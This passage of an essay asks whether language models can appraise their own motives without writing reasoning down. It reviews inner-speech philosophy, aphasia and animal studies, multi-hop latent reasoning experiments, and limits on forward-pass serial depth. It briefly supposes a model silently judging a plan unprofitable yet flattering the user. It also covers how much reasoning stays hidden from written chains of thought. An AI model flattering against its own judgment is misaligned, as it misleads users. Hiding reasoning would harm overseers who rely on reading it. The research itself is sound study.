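Thinking may sometimes require inner speech. Wade Munroe considers a person who does a long sum in their head and keeps repeating "six" until they need the number again. On the theory of working memory that Munroe adopts, only the sound of the word stays in memory, so the person must later interpret their own inner speech to continue the sum. Language models write down intermediate results for a similar reason. But this example involves a long calculation, and a brief appraisal of one motive might not require inner speech.

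Bermúdez considers Clark's account correct but incomplete, because Clark shows only that people do use language to think about their thoughts, not that they must. This difference matters for attributing values. If Clark is right and Bermúdez is wrong, reflection without words is still reflection, though it may be slower, cruder and harder to sustain.

### Carruthers: inner speech is not the decision

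Clark and Bermúdez both give inner speech an important role. Peter Carruthers thinks people misunderstand this role. He once held that some thinking takes place in inner speech, but he has come to believe that a sentence in inner speech is never itself a judgment or a decision.

In *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, an interview with Steve Ayan, Carruthers argues that judgments and decisions are never conscious under either of two leading accounts of consciousness. According to the first, a mental state is conscious if it is in working memory and so available to the rest of the mind. Carruthers thinks that only sensory contents, such as images and the sound of inner speech, enter working memory, while judgments and decisions are abstract and do not. According to the second, a state is conscious if its owner knows of it without interpretation. Carruthers claims that people know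 their own judgments only by interpreting their inner speech, imagery and behavior, much as they interpret other people. As evidence for this last claim, he cites findings that people readily make up explanations of themselves without realizing it, and disorders such as schizophrenia, in which insight into oneself and insight into others are impaired together.

Suppose Maya says to herself, "That's it, I'm quitting." In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2007), Carruthers argues that a decision should settle what to do without further reasoning, and that a sentence in inner speech cannot do this. Maya's sentence will affect what she does only if she takes it to express a decision and wants to carry out her decisions. The sentence is therefore one cause of her quitting, but the decision itself is made unconsciously. Carruthers still holds that conscious reflection affects behavior and interacts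 with unconscious processes.

This is awkward for anyone who identifies reflection with inner speech. If Carruthers is right, Maya's inner monologue does not contain her judgment about the craving. She could go through all of it without endorsing anything, and she could come to endorse her wish to quit without any inner speech. The words would be partly evidence of her attitude and partly a way of influencing it. Bermúdez could accept much of this, since he too thinks that the underlying thoughts are unconscious and that people reflect on them through sentences.

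The view has many critics. Lurz (2009), in *Feigning Introspective Blindness for Thought*, argues that Carruthers's reasons for allowing people direct access to their perceptions apply equally to their thoughts. Johannes Roessler objects that people don't normally learn what they think by eavesdropping on themselves. On his view, Maya knows that she is deciding to quit because she is the one doing it, just as she knows that she is walking home. If Roessler is right, a sentence in inner speech can be part of making up one's mind. But it doesn't follow that every decision includes such a sentence, or that every such sentence is part of a decision, since smokers can repeatedly tell themselves that they are quitting without deciding to.

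### People who have lost language

Evidence that someone can think without words does not show that they can reflect without them. Monitoring, the ability to keep track of one's own mental states, is more relevant. People use it when they notice that they have forgotten a name. Reflective endorsement also requires the agent to evaluate a motive after noticing it.

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. In *Evidence for Cognition without Grammar* (2000), Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal tested a man known as S.A., whose aphasia was so severe that he could hardly produce or understand sentences. He passed false-belief tests, which require a person to work out what someone else will think when that other person doesn't know something they know, for example that a familiar container holds something unexpected. He also did well on tests of causal reasoning.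 Varley, Siegal and Stephen Want reported a similar result for another patient in 2001.

These patients still had some language. *Impaired Reasoning and Problem-Solving in Individuals with Language Impairment Due to Aphasia* points out that the patients in such case studies had lost mainly grammar and scored well above chance when matching single words to pictures, so they may have kept some inner speech. The paper proposes a tougher test, which is to study people who cannot produce meaningful language and fail even at matching words to pictures. Such patients are rare. In these researchers' studies they reasoned badly, while patients who had lost mainly grammar did relatively well. But brain damage extensive enough to destroy word meaning may also destroy other things that reasoning needs.

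Results from other patients don't clearly support either side. *Theory of Mind Deficits in Non-Fluent Primary Progressive Aphasia* reports on 14 people with a degenerative disease that erodes grammar and fluent speech. They watched videos without words and judged whether each ending made sense given what a character falsely believed. They were less accurate than healthy people, and their ability to repeat sentences of varying complexity was the best predictor of their scores. Because this is a correlation in people whose brains are deteriorating, it can't show that the loss of grammar caused their errors. Bánréti, Hoffmann and Vincze (2016), in *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease*, showed photographs of everyday scenes to three people with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, and asked what the people in the pictures might be thinking. The patients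 answered in the first person, as the character, and none of them used a form like "she thinks that he is late". They seem to have had an idea of what the character was thinking, but not the grammar people normally use to report it.

In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication rather than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review this literature alongside brain imaging studies. A network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds strongly when people understand or produce language, but little or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other people's minds. Some people with aphasia who have lost most of this network can still do these tasks. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson conclude that thought doesn't require language.

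These studies are good evidence that adults can think in a wide range of ways without using words at the time. The tests of false belief also count against Bermúdez, who holds that consciously attributing a belief to someone requires a sentence. But those tests concern other people's attitudes, and nobody asked S.A. in them to monitor his own states, let alone to say whether he approved of one of his own desires.

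All of these adults had learned a language before they lost it, and learning it may have taught them to think about minds. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf signers in Nicaragua, where a new sign language has developed since the late 1970s. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (2009), they report that adults who had grown up with an early form of the language used few signs for mental states and did not show an understanding of false beliefs on a test that required little language. Over the two years of the study, some of them learned more of the language, and their understanding of false beliefs improved. This suggests that people may need words to learn how to think about minds, even if they don't need words to do it afterward. Language models are more like the people with aphasia than like animals in this respect, because they are trained on text before they do any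 silent computing for a user.

### Minds with little or no inner speech

Psychologists can also disrupt inner speech temporarily by having people talk during another task. Bernués and Jorba describe an experiment by Evans and Brooks (1981) in which people judged whether conclusions followed from premises while repeating a counting sequence. They did no worse than people who stayed silent, and they answered faster. Bernués and Jorba consider this part of a conclusive case against Bermúdez. It seems to me weaker evidence about language than that, because the problems consisted of sentences, such as "If it is not a triangle, then it is not red."

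 The participants did not need inner speech to supply them, and Bermúdez allows sentences that are not inner.

Newton and de Villiers (2007) found that people failed a false-belief test when they had to repeat speech at the same time. Dungan and Saxe (2012) compared repeating speech with reproducing rhythms and found that both interfered, so the earlier failure may have come from the effort of repeating and not from the loss of words. Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus (2011) had adults watch wordless cartoons and choose the more plausible ending while repeating speech from headphones. The repetition made them worse overall, but the drop was no larger for stories that depended on a character's belief. These experiments all tested how people reason about others' beliefs rather than their own.

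People sometimes think without words even when nothing interferes with their inner speech. Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that sounds at random moments, has them note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and interviews them about it in detail. In a study by Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), 30 students described ten such moments each. They reported inner speech in 26% of the samples and unsymbolized thinking in 22%. Unsymbolized thinking is a definite thought without words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will turn up in his car or his truck.

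Bernués and Jorba argue that a person who picks out an unsymbolized thought and examines it has made a wordless thought the object of another thought, which Bermúdez's premise 3 rules out. But people mostly do this examining afterwards, in words, during an interview. And if Carruthers is right, they may partly construct the thought when they interpret what they remember. The reports are fairly good evidence that people think without words, but much poorer evidence that they monitor their thoughts without words. Wondering about a truck is also very different from wondering about one's motives.

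*Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024) compared 46 adults who reported very little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan call the near-absence of inner speech anendophasia. The people with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, but they switched between tasks just as well. Bernués and Jorba note that the deficits did not appear in those who talked aloud during the tasks. The study did not test whether participants could evaluate their own motives. It would be surprising if they couldn't, since somebody would probably have noticed. This is a good reason to doubt that endorsement requires *inner* speech, but it doesn't show that endorsement is possible without language, because these people talk and write like everyone else.

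Young children provide similar evidence. Psychologists often say that inner speech begins at about six or seven. In one study that Bernués and Jorba describe, children aged four to six learned an invented category, "blickets", picked out the toys that belonged to it and said how sure they were. They became less sure when an expert disagreed. In another, children between two and a half and four and a half showed how sure they were of a memory by pointing to a picture of a confident or a doubtful character, and could ask for a hint when they thought they had got it wrong. These children were monitoring their own beliefs and memories, perhaps without inner speech. But they already spoke a language, and an adult had asked them the question in words.

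### Animals that monitor themselves

Monkeys have no public language. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, had them find it among several others. A correct choice earned a favorite food. On some trials, a monkey could decline the test before seeing the options and receive a guaranteed but less preferred food. *Are There Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper on a similar test with an arctic fox, summarizes the results. After longer delays, the monkeys remembered less and declined more tests. When they could decline but took the test, they did well even after long delays.

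Later experiments extended this to other kinds of memories and responses. In *Rhesus Monkeys Metacognitively Monitor Memories of the Order of Events*, monkeys saw a series of images and then had to judge the order of two of them. They tended to decline the harder tests, in which few images had come between the two. They were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Kornell, Son and Terrace had monkeys bet on answers they had already given. A high bet earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet always earned a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after errors. According to the review *Metacognition in Nonhuman Primates*, there is strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories.

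Carruthers is unconvinced that the animals represent their memories at all. A hungry animal looks for food without thinking about its hunger, and a weak memory might similarly lead a monkey to decline a test without any thought that the memory is weak. Hampton's design can't easily exclude this explanation. It does exclude some simpler ones, such as a response to the difficulty of the pictures on display, because the monkeys chose before they saw the options. The experiments show monitoring without words if monitoring means using information about one's own state to guide a choice, but perhaps not if it means representing that state as one's own.

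Even on the more generous reading, the monkeys monitor only their memory. A monkey that declines a test shows no sign of objecting to its own forgetfulness, and it has not evaluated any of its desires.

Chimpanzees come closer to thinking about their own attitudes. In *Chimpanzees Use Self-Distraction to Cope with Impulsivity* (2007), Theodore Evans and Michael Beran let candies pile up for as long as a chimpanzee refrained from taking them. The animals held out longer when they had toys to play with. They also played with the toys more when the candies were within reach, so they seem to have been managing their impulse, not just passing the time. An animal that treats its impulse as an obstacle might represent that impulse in some way. But waiting earned more candy, so a chimpanzee could distract itself because it wanted the larger pile more, without any view about which desire should move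 it. Frankfurt's wanton, who can plan but doesn't care which desire he acts on, could do the same.

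## What can language models work out without writing steps?

If a language model couldn't combine two facts without writing out steps, it probably couldn't appraise its own flattery without writing either. The ability to combine facts is easier to test than anything about a model's attitudes. Researchers have tested it mainly with multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining two or more separately learned facts.

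### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The obvious way to reach the answer, "Austin", takes two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity because it connects the two facts, although the sentence never mentions it. A model allowed to write a chain of thought can first write "Dallas is in Texas" and continue from there. If it has to answer immediately, it can identify Texas only in its hidden states.

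The answer "Austin" doesn't prove that it did. The model may have seen a similar sentence in training and memorized the ending, or it may associate Dallas with Austin because the two cities often appear in the same texts. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" might also give that answer if the song were missing from the sentence, because few spouses of performers are as well known. An experiment therefore has to rule out such shortcuts or find the bridge inside the model.

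Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since the model may not know where Dallas is. Ofir Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often models got a two-hop question wrong when they could answer both of its parts. This rate, which they called the compositionality gap, did not shrink as models got larger. Either the models didn't take the middle step, or they took it and then failed to use the result.

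### Looking for the middle step

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for each hop separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They ran 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types through three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test for the first hop, they took the hidden state at the end of the song's title and measured how strongly it pointed to the word "Stevie". Then they replaced the song with "Thriller", by Michael Jackson, and measured again. At the best layer, the original song gave the higher score in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

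For the second hop, they calculated what would happen if they nudged the hidden state slightly toward "Stevie". If the model uses the bridge, its prediction should move closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 61% to 65% of cases, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. Evidence of both hops appeared together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

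This is fairly weak evidence on average, especially since any increase counted, however small. But the results varied widely. For prompts about the national anthem of the country led by a given president, both hops showed up in 66% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and how the researchers varied the prompt. Yang and colleagues also examined only one layer at a time, so they could have missed a middle step that was spread over several.

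In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated when each hop happens. They started with 82,020 two-hop queries and, for each of six models, removed those the model could still answer without the song or the word "performer". To read a hidden state, they copied it into a separate run of the same model, prompted to briefly describe whatever stood in that position. If the model described John Lennon, they counted the state as containing him.

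The researchers could find the bridge at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases. It usually appeared in the early layers, and the answer in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. In a 40-layer version of LLaMA-2, for example, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average and the answer around layer 17.

In other cases, the model could answer both parts separately but got the combined query wrong. The bridge often still appeared, but in four of the six models it did so at a later layer, on average, than in the successful cases. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model identified John Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his wife's name had already run. They tested this with back-patching, in which they inserted a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and let the computation continue from there. This corrected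 between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

These percentages are probably somewhat too high. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs, so some of the successes may have been luck. Still, the result fits how these models are built. Writing "John Lennon" would also have brought the name back to the first layer, and back-patching similarly returns information to an earlier layer without writing anything.

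*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model resolves the hops one after another in successive groups of layers. If the order can vary, a bridge that appears late may not always be the cause of a failure.

### Testing with invented facts

Removing shortcuts from questions about the real world is hard because nobody can easily check everything a model was trained on. A later test from Yang's group tried to exclude questions whose answers a model could have learned from texts that mention the first and last items together. The best models did well when the bridge was a country but very badly when it was a year, as in "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" Memorization seems to explain much, but not all, of the success on less careful tests.

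Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on 2,000 made-up entities, each with 20 random facts. They split the facts into a large group (95%) and a small one (5%) and trained the model on all of them. They also trained it on many of the two-hop conclusions that follow from facts in the large group. They then tested it on conclusions it had not seen.

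After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on unseen conclusions from the large group had never exceeded 9.2%. Most researchers would have stopped there, but Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these conclusions rose to almost 100%. This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is known as grokking. Accuracy on conclusions from the small group was still zero after two million steps.

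The researchers traced this to where the model stored its facts. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second, so a fact had to be stored in both places to be usable in either position. Training encouraged the model to store a second copy only of facts that appeared as the second hop of some conclusion, which those in the small group never did. When a question required one of these facts as its second hop, the upper layers received the right bridge but had no copy of the fact to look up. The model could still use facts from the small group to compare two entities, for example by age, because it could look up the two facts in parallel.

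It was unclear how far findings from a toy model trained on random triplets applied to GPT-4o. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts in ordinary English to four full-scale language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. They did this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples after pretraining, the main training on a huge amount of text. For example, the models learned that Russ is married to Hay, and separately that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 such chains, training also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without steps, so the models could learn how such questions work. The two-hop questions for the other 243 chains were kept for the test.

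The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. They also did well on the test questions when they could write out their reasoning, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing," but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The paper was originally called *The Two-Hop Curse*.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans tried two fixes. They trained the first fact of each chain into lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, because Wang's and Biran's results suggested that storage order was the problem. Accuracy stayed around chance. Storage order could not have explained the whole failure, because facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay in a middle layer when it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the training questions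 but not for new ones.

Llama 3 could answer some of the questions without writing steps if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. The result for shared documents is hard to interpret, since a model that has repeatedly seen Russ and Showing together may have learned to associate them without going through Hay.

The best evidence came from questions that required combining an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favorite programming language. Then they asked it who created her favorite language. Llama 3 had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but no text in its training connected him with Nadia. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it combined them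 correctly about 20% of the time. That is a poor score for a task that looks trivial, since the model could presumably recall both facts in well over half the cases. But no shortcut could have produced the correct answers, so they are close to proof that a language model can take a reasoning step without writing it down.

### Why some facts combine and others don't

Balesni and colleagues suggested that the trouble arises because the bridge between the two facts has two roles. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns to produce the word "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to respond to the word "Hay" when it reads it. Training doesn't force the model to use the same internal pattern for both, so it may reach a hidden state that is good for saying "Hay" but useless for looking up where Hay was born. Writing solves this because the model then reads the word it has just produced.

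This was a guess at the time, and Balesni and colleagues were surprised that a single real fact made such a difference. Later experiments support the guess. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added a very simple exercise to the training, in which the model sees the bridge and must repeat it, as if answering "Hay" with "Hay". In artificial settings, this was enough to make models combine facts they had learned only separately. The exercise adds no information about the world, so it presumably works by linking the pattern for reading a name to the pattern for producing it.

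*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in models that failed, the lower layers had correctly formed the bridge between the two facts. The upper layers had also learned the second fact, but mainly as something to output, so they did not use the bridge for further reasoning. A training method that lets the model reuse the same reasoning machinery, much as recurrent depth does, improved the results substantially.

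In November 2026, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* traced the curse to how models learn new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to give, but the second hop requires an entity that the model can look something up about. When the researchers stored new facts in the form in which the model reads them, the model combined these facts more often than it combined facts it already knew. The curse therefore seems to result from how fine-tuning stores facts, and to be poor evidence of what a forward pass can do.

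This may also help explain the difference between countries and years. Training texts often mention France both as an answer (where is Lyon?) and as a subject (who governs France?), but they mention 1984 mostly as the date of something else. A model would then have much more practice at recalling facts about a given country than about a given year.

### Texas, California and a rabbit

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred an unwritten step from accuracy or from what they could decode. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this step in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it completed the sentence about Dallas. They built a more readable approximation of the model from about 30 million "features", internal patterns that each become active for a recognizable kind of content, such as mentions of Texas.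 They then identified which features had activated which others on the way to the answer.

The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to "Austin". It also contained shortcuts, so the model was apparently using reasoning and association at the same time, though the earlier debate often treated them as alternatives.

A trace through an approximation is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged but made the model continue with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features found for a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still said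 Dallas. If the model had memorized the answer and the Texas features had played no part in producing it, replacing them should not have produced the capital of California.

The same model also prepares for words it has yet to write. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both features there and added one for "green", the probabilities for the last word of the line changed. The same change had no effect at any other position they tried, so the line break seems to be where the model settled on a rhyme.

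Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or their tools may have missed the plan. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The Dallas and rabbit cases are good evidence that a model sometimes works this way, but they don't show how often it does.

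### How far recent models get

Accuracy is a better measure of how often models work out answers without writing steps, if the questions exclude shortcuts. Ryan Greenblatt wrote such questions for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), using real facts that current models know. A two-hop question might ask which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The facts are so unrelated that few texts can have mentioned them together, and always guessing the most common answer would score less than 5%.

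Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly gave the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches selenium's atomic number. This takes three steps: selenium is element 34, the 34th state was Kansas, and the motto of Kansas is "Ad astra per aspera". The model had to begin its reply with the motto rather than write out these steps first.

Greenblatt also tried putting meaningless filler text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. This gives the model more positions to compute at but no written steps to build on.

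| Model and condition | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering at once | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, answering at once | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, answering at once | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with written reasoning | over 95% | over 95% |

(The GPT-4 row gives its best result with or without such help.) On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance when it could not write out steps. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of those right too.

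Missing knowledge explains almost none of the gap, since Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly. Without written steps, it still did worse on the two-hop questions than Opus 4, whose best score was 31%, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

Unreported reasoning may have inflated the Gemini scores. Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He put the chance that unreported reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%, partly because hidden written reasoning should also have solved the four-hop questions.

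Language models seem to have more difficulty recalling facts in the middle of a computation than handling the number of steps. When Greenblatt put tables with the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the material, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions, without writing anything first. The task is mostly matching entries in one table with entries in the next, but it involves up to four steps, each depending on the one before. Balesni and colleagues had found the same advantage for facts in the prompt with a much weaker model.

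In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed two test questions for 2026. His prediction has turned out to be at least partly wrong. The easier question is to add uranium's atomic number, 92, to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, 76. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder question is to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered "lead" 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 never got it right in 128 attempts.

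A similar gap appears on more varied math problems. Greenblatt collected 907 mostly easy competition problems, many of them from American middle school contests. He avoided the best-known test sets because Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of their problems correctly at once and did no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones, which suggests that it had memorized the answers. On the new collection, it solved 45% at once, 51% with filler and about 91% when it could reason in writing. Many people would want scrap paper for the problems it could solve about half the time without writing, which Opus 4.5 estimated would take a typical qualifier for a selective high school competition three to four minutes.

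AI companies have released stronger models since Greenblatt ran these tests, so his scores are best read as a minimum for what models can do in late 2026. GPT-4, released in 2023, could barely answer two-hop questions, and within three years the best model answered a third of three-hop questions correctly. Still, the best score without written steps fell from 60% on two-hop questions to roughly chance on four-hop questions, while Opus 4.5 with written reasoning stayed above 95% throughout.

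### From Texas to the model's own motives

The Texas features represent an intermediate conclusion that the model never wrote down, and changing them changed its answer. This shows that a language model can reason outside the text it writes. But the conclusion was about geography, not about the model's own inclinations. Similarly, if a model silently worked out that the meal kits lose money and praised the plan anyway, it would have made an inference about the plan without considering its own inclination to praise it.

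The planned rhyme comes a little closer to reflection, because the model's representation of "rabbit" stands for a word that the model itself is about to write, and it had "habit" as an alternative. However, choosing between two rhymes is choosing a means to a poem, which Frankfurt's wanton can also do. To disapprove of its flattery, the model would need a hidden state that represents the inclination to flatter as its own, and would then have to use that state to reach a verdict. Whether models represent their own states at all is a question for other experiments.

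If they do, the multi-hop results suggest a further obstacle. Models often fail to combine facts that they learned separately, even when they can recall each one reliably. A model may have learned from thousands of texts that flattery costs people money, and may also represent that it is flattering this user, yet not combine the two in a forward pass. A sentence about the harm that flattery does, either in the prompt or written by the model itself, would probably help, since models combine facts much more easily when the facts are in their context.

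## How much step-by-step work fits into one forward pass?

In Greenblatt's tests, models that could not write out steps scored roughly at chance on four-hop questions. One possible reason is that they ran out of layers, since each layer depends on the output of the one below. This suggests an argument that a model can reflect only by writing, because examining one's own motives takes many steps and a single forward pass has room for only a few. The argument is reasonable for long deliberation but much weaker for a brief appraisal of a single motive.

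### Counting the steps

Serial depth is the largest number of computational steps that must happen one after another. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 60 layers has a serial depth of 60 in a single forward pass. A longer prompt barely changes this, because attention never passes a result from a later layer back to an earlier one. The model does far more work on a prompt of 100,000 tokens than on a prompt of ten, but it does the extra work in parallel.

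Each token the model writes feeds a result back into layer 1, so it can add another 60 layers to the chain. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the chain can be up to 60,000 layers long. It will usually be shorter, because later steps don't build on many of the tokens.

Layers are a rough unit, and it isn't always clear what counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count basic operations on at most two numbers instead. Adding up eight numbers takes three rounds of such operations, because the pairs can be added simultaneously, and adding up $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 27B with a text of $T$ tokens, they calculate that the depth of one pass is at most

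$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to a total of more than 11,000. Most of these operations add up long lists of numbers inside each layer, so the number of layers is a better guide than the total to how many conclusions can build on one another.

The depth of a forward pass has grown slowly. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate that if past trends continue, it will increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Serial depth limits how long a chain of reasoning can be, but a deep computation need not contain any reasoning. In their example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 61 layers, looks unusually deep by their measure because it repeats a small normalization many times in every layer. Each repetition handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned.

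(All this applies to ordinary transformers, the type of network described so far. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument* (2026) points out that some looped designs may escape the limit.)

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Suppose a model has to find the final order of five cups after 1,000 instructions for rearranging them. Following the instructions one at a time takes 1,000 steps, which a model with 60 layers can't do in one pass. A faster method is to merge neighboring pairs of instructions into single rearrangements, then merge the results in pairs until one remains. This takes only ten rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers is fixed, so any given model that uses this method will fail on a long enough list. Computer scientists believe that no other method avoids this problem.

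Researchers state such limits precisely using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some bits into one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length $n$ takes a separate circuit for each $n$. In the circuit classes below, size may grow no faster than some polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$, and the circuits must be uniform, meaning that a simple program can generate them all.

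- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow in proportion to $\log n$, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
- L contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with an amount of working memory proportional to $\log n$.
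- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is polynomial in $n$.

Each class contains the one before:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. Such proofs show that a circuit of constant depth can simulate each layer. The circuit needs majority gates because attention averages over many tokens. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives another circuit of constant depth.

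The proof assumes that the numbers inside the model have a precision proportional to $\log n$ bits, just enough to point to any token in the input. Some earlier proofs that transformers can compute any computable function had assumed infinite precision. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, showed that the limit still holds at precision far beyond what is practical. Real models are more restricted because they use a fixed number of bits, such as 16. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a fixed-precision transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in AC⁰.

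Only some of the resulting impossibility claims are certain. Mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ does not include the majority problem, so a transformer with fixed precision cannot tell, for inputs of every length, whether most of the bits are 1. The claim about the cups requires TC⁰ to be smaller than NC¹, which nobody has proved. Similarly, the claim that transformers can't solve systems of linear equations in one pass requires TC⁰ to be smaller than P. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) list even the separation of TC⁰ from P as an open question in their August survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Most experts expect TC⁰ to differ from both classes.

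These limits also concern inputs that grow without end. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when the input is short. If merging a pair of instructions for the cups took four layers, a 60-layer model could do 15 rounds of merging, enough for more than 32,000 instructions. Training might not teach it this shortcut, though. Some problems have no known shortcut of this kind, including a standard form of planning in which the results of actions are uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a reason to expect a shallow network to struggle to do much planning in one pass.

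### What written steps add

Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, that they probably couldn't solve without one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes. If $t(n)$ is that number for an input of length $n$, and $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the class of problems it can then solve, their result is roughly

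$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The left-hand side means that a transformer can imitate each step of the Turing machine by writing one token. The right-hand side limits how much written steps can help. Both sides assume logarithmic precision. The left also assumes slight changes to the standard transformer design and a simplified form of attention that averages over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest.

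With later refinements from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, the results are as follows.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | The cups and similar problems, but nothing that takes much more than *n*² time |
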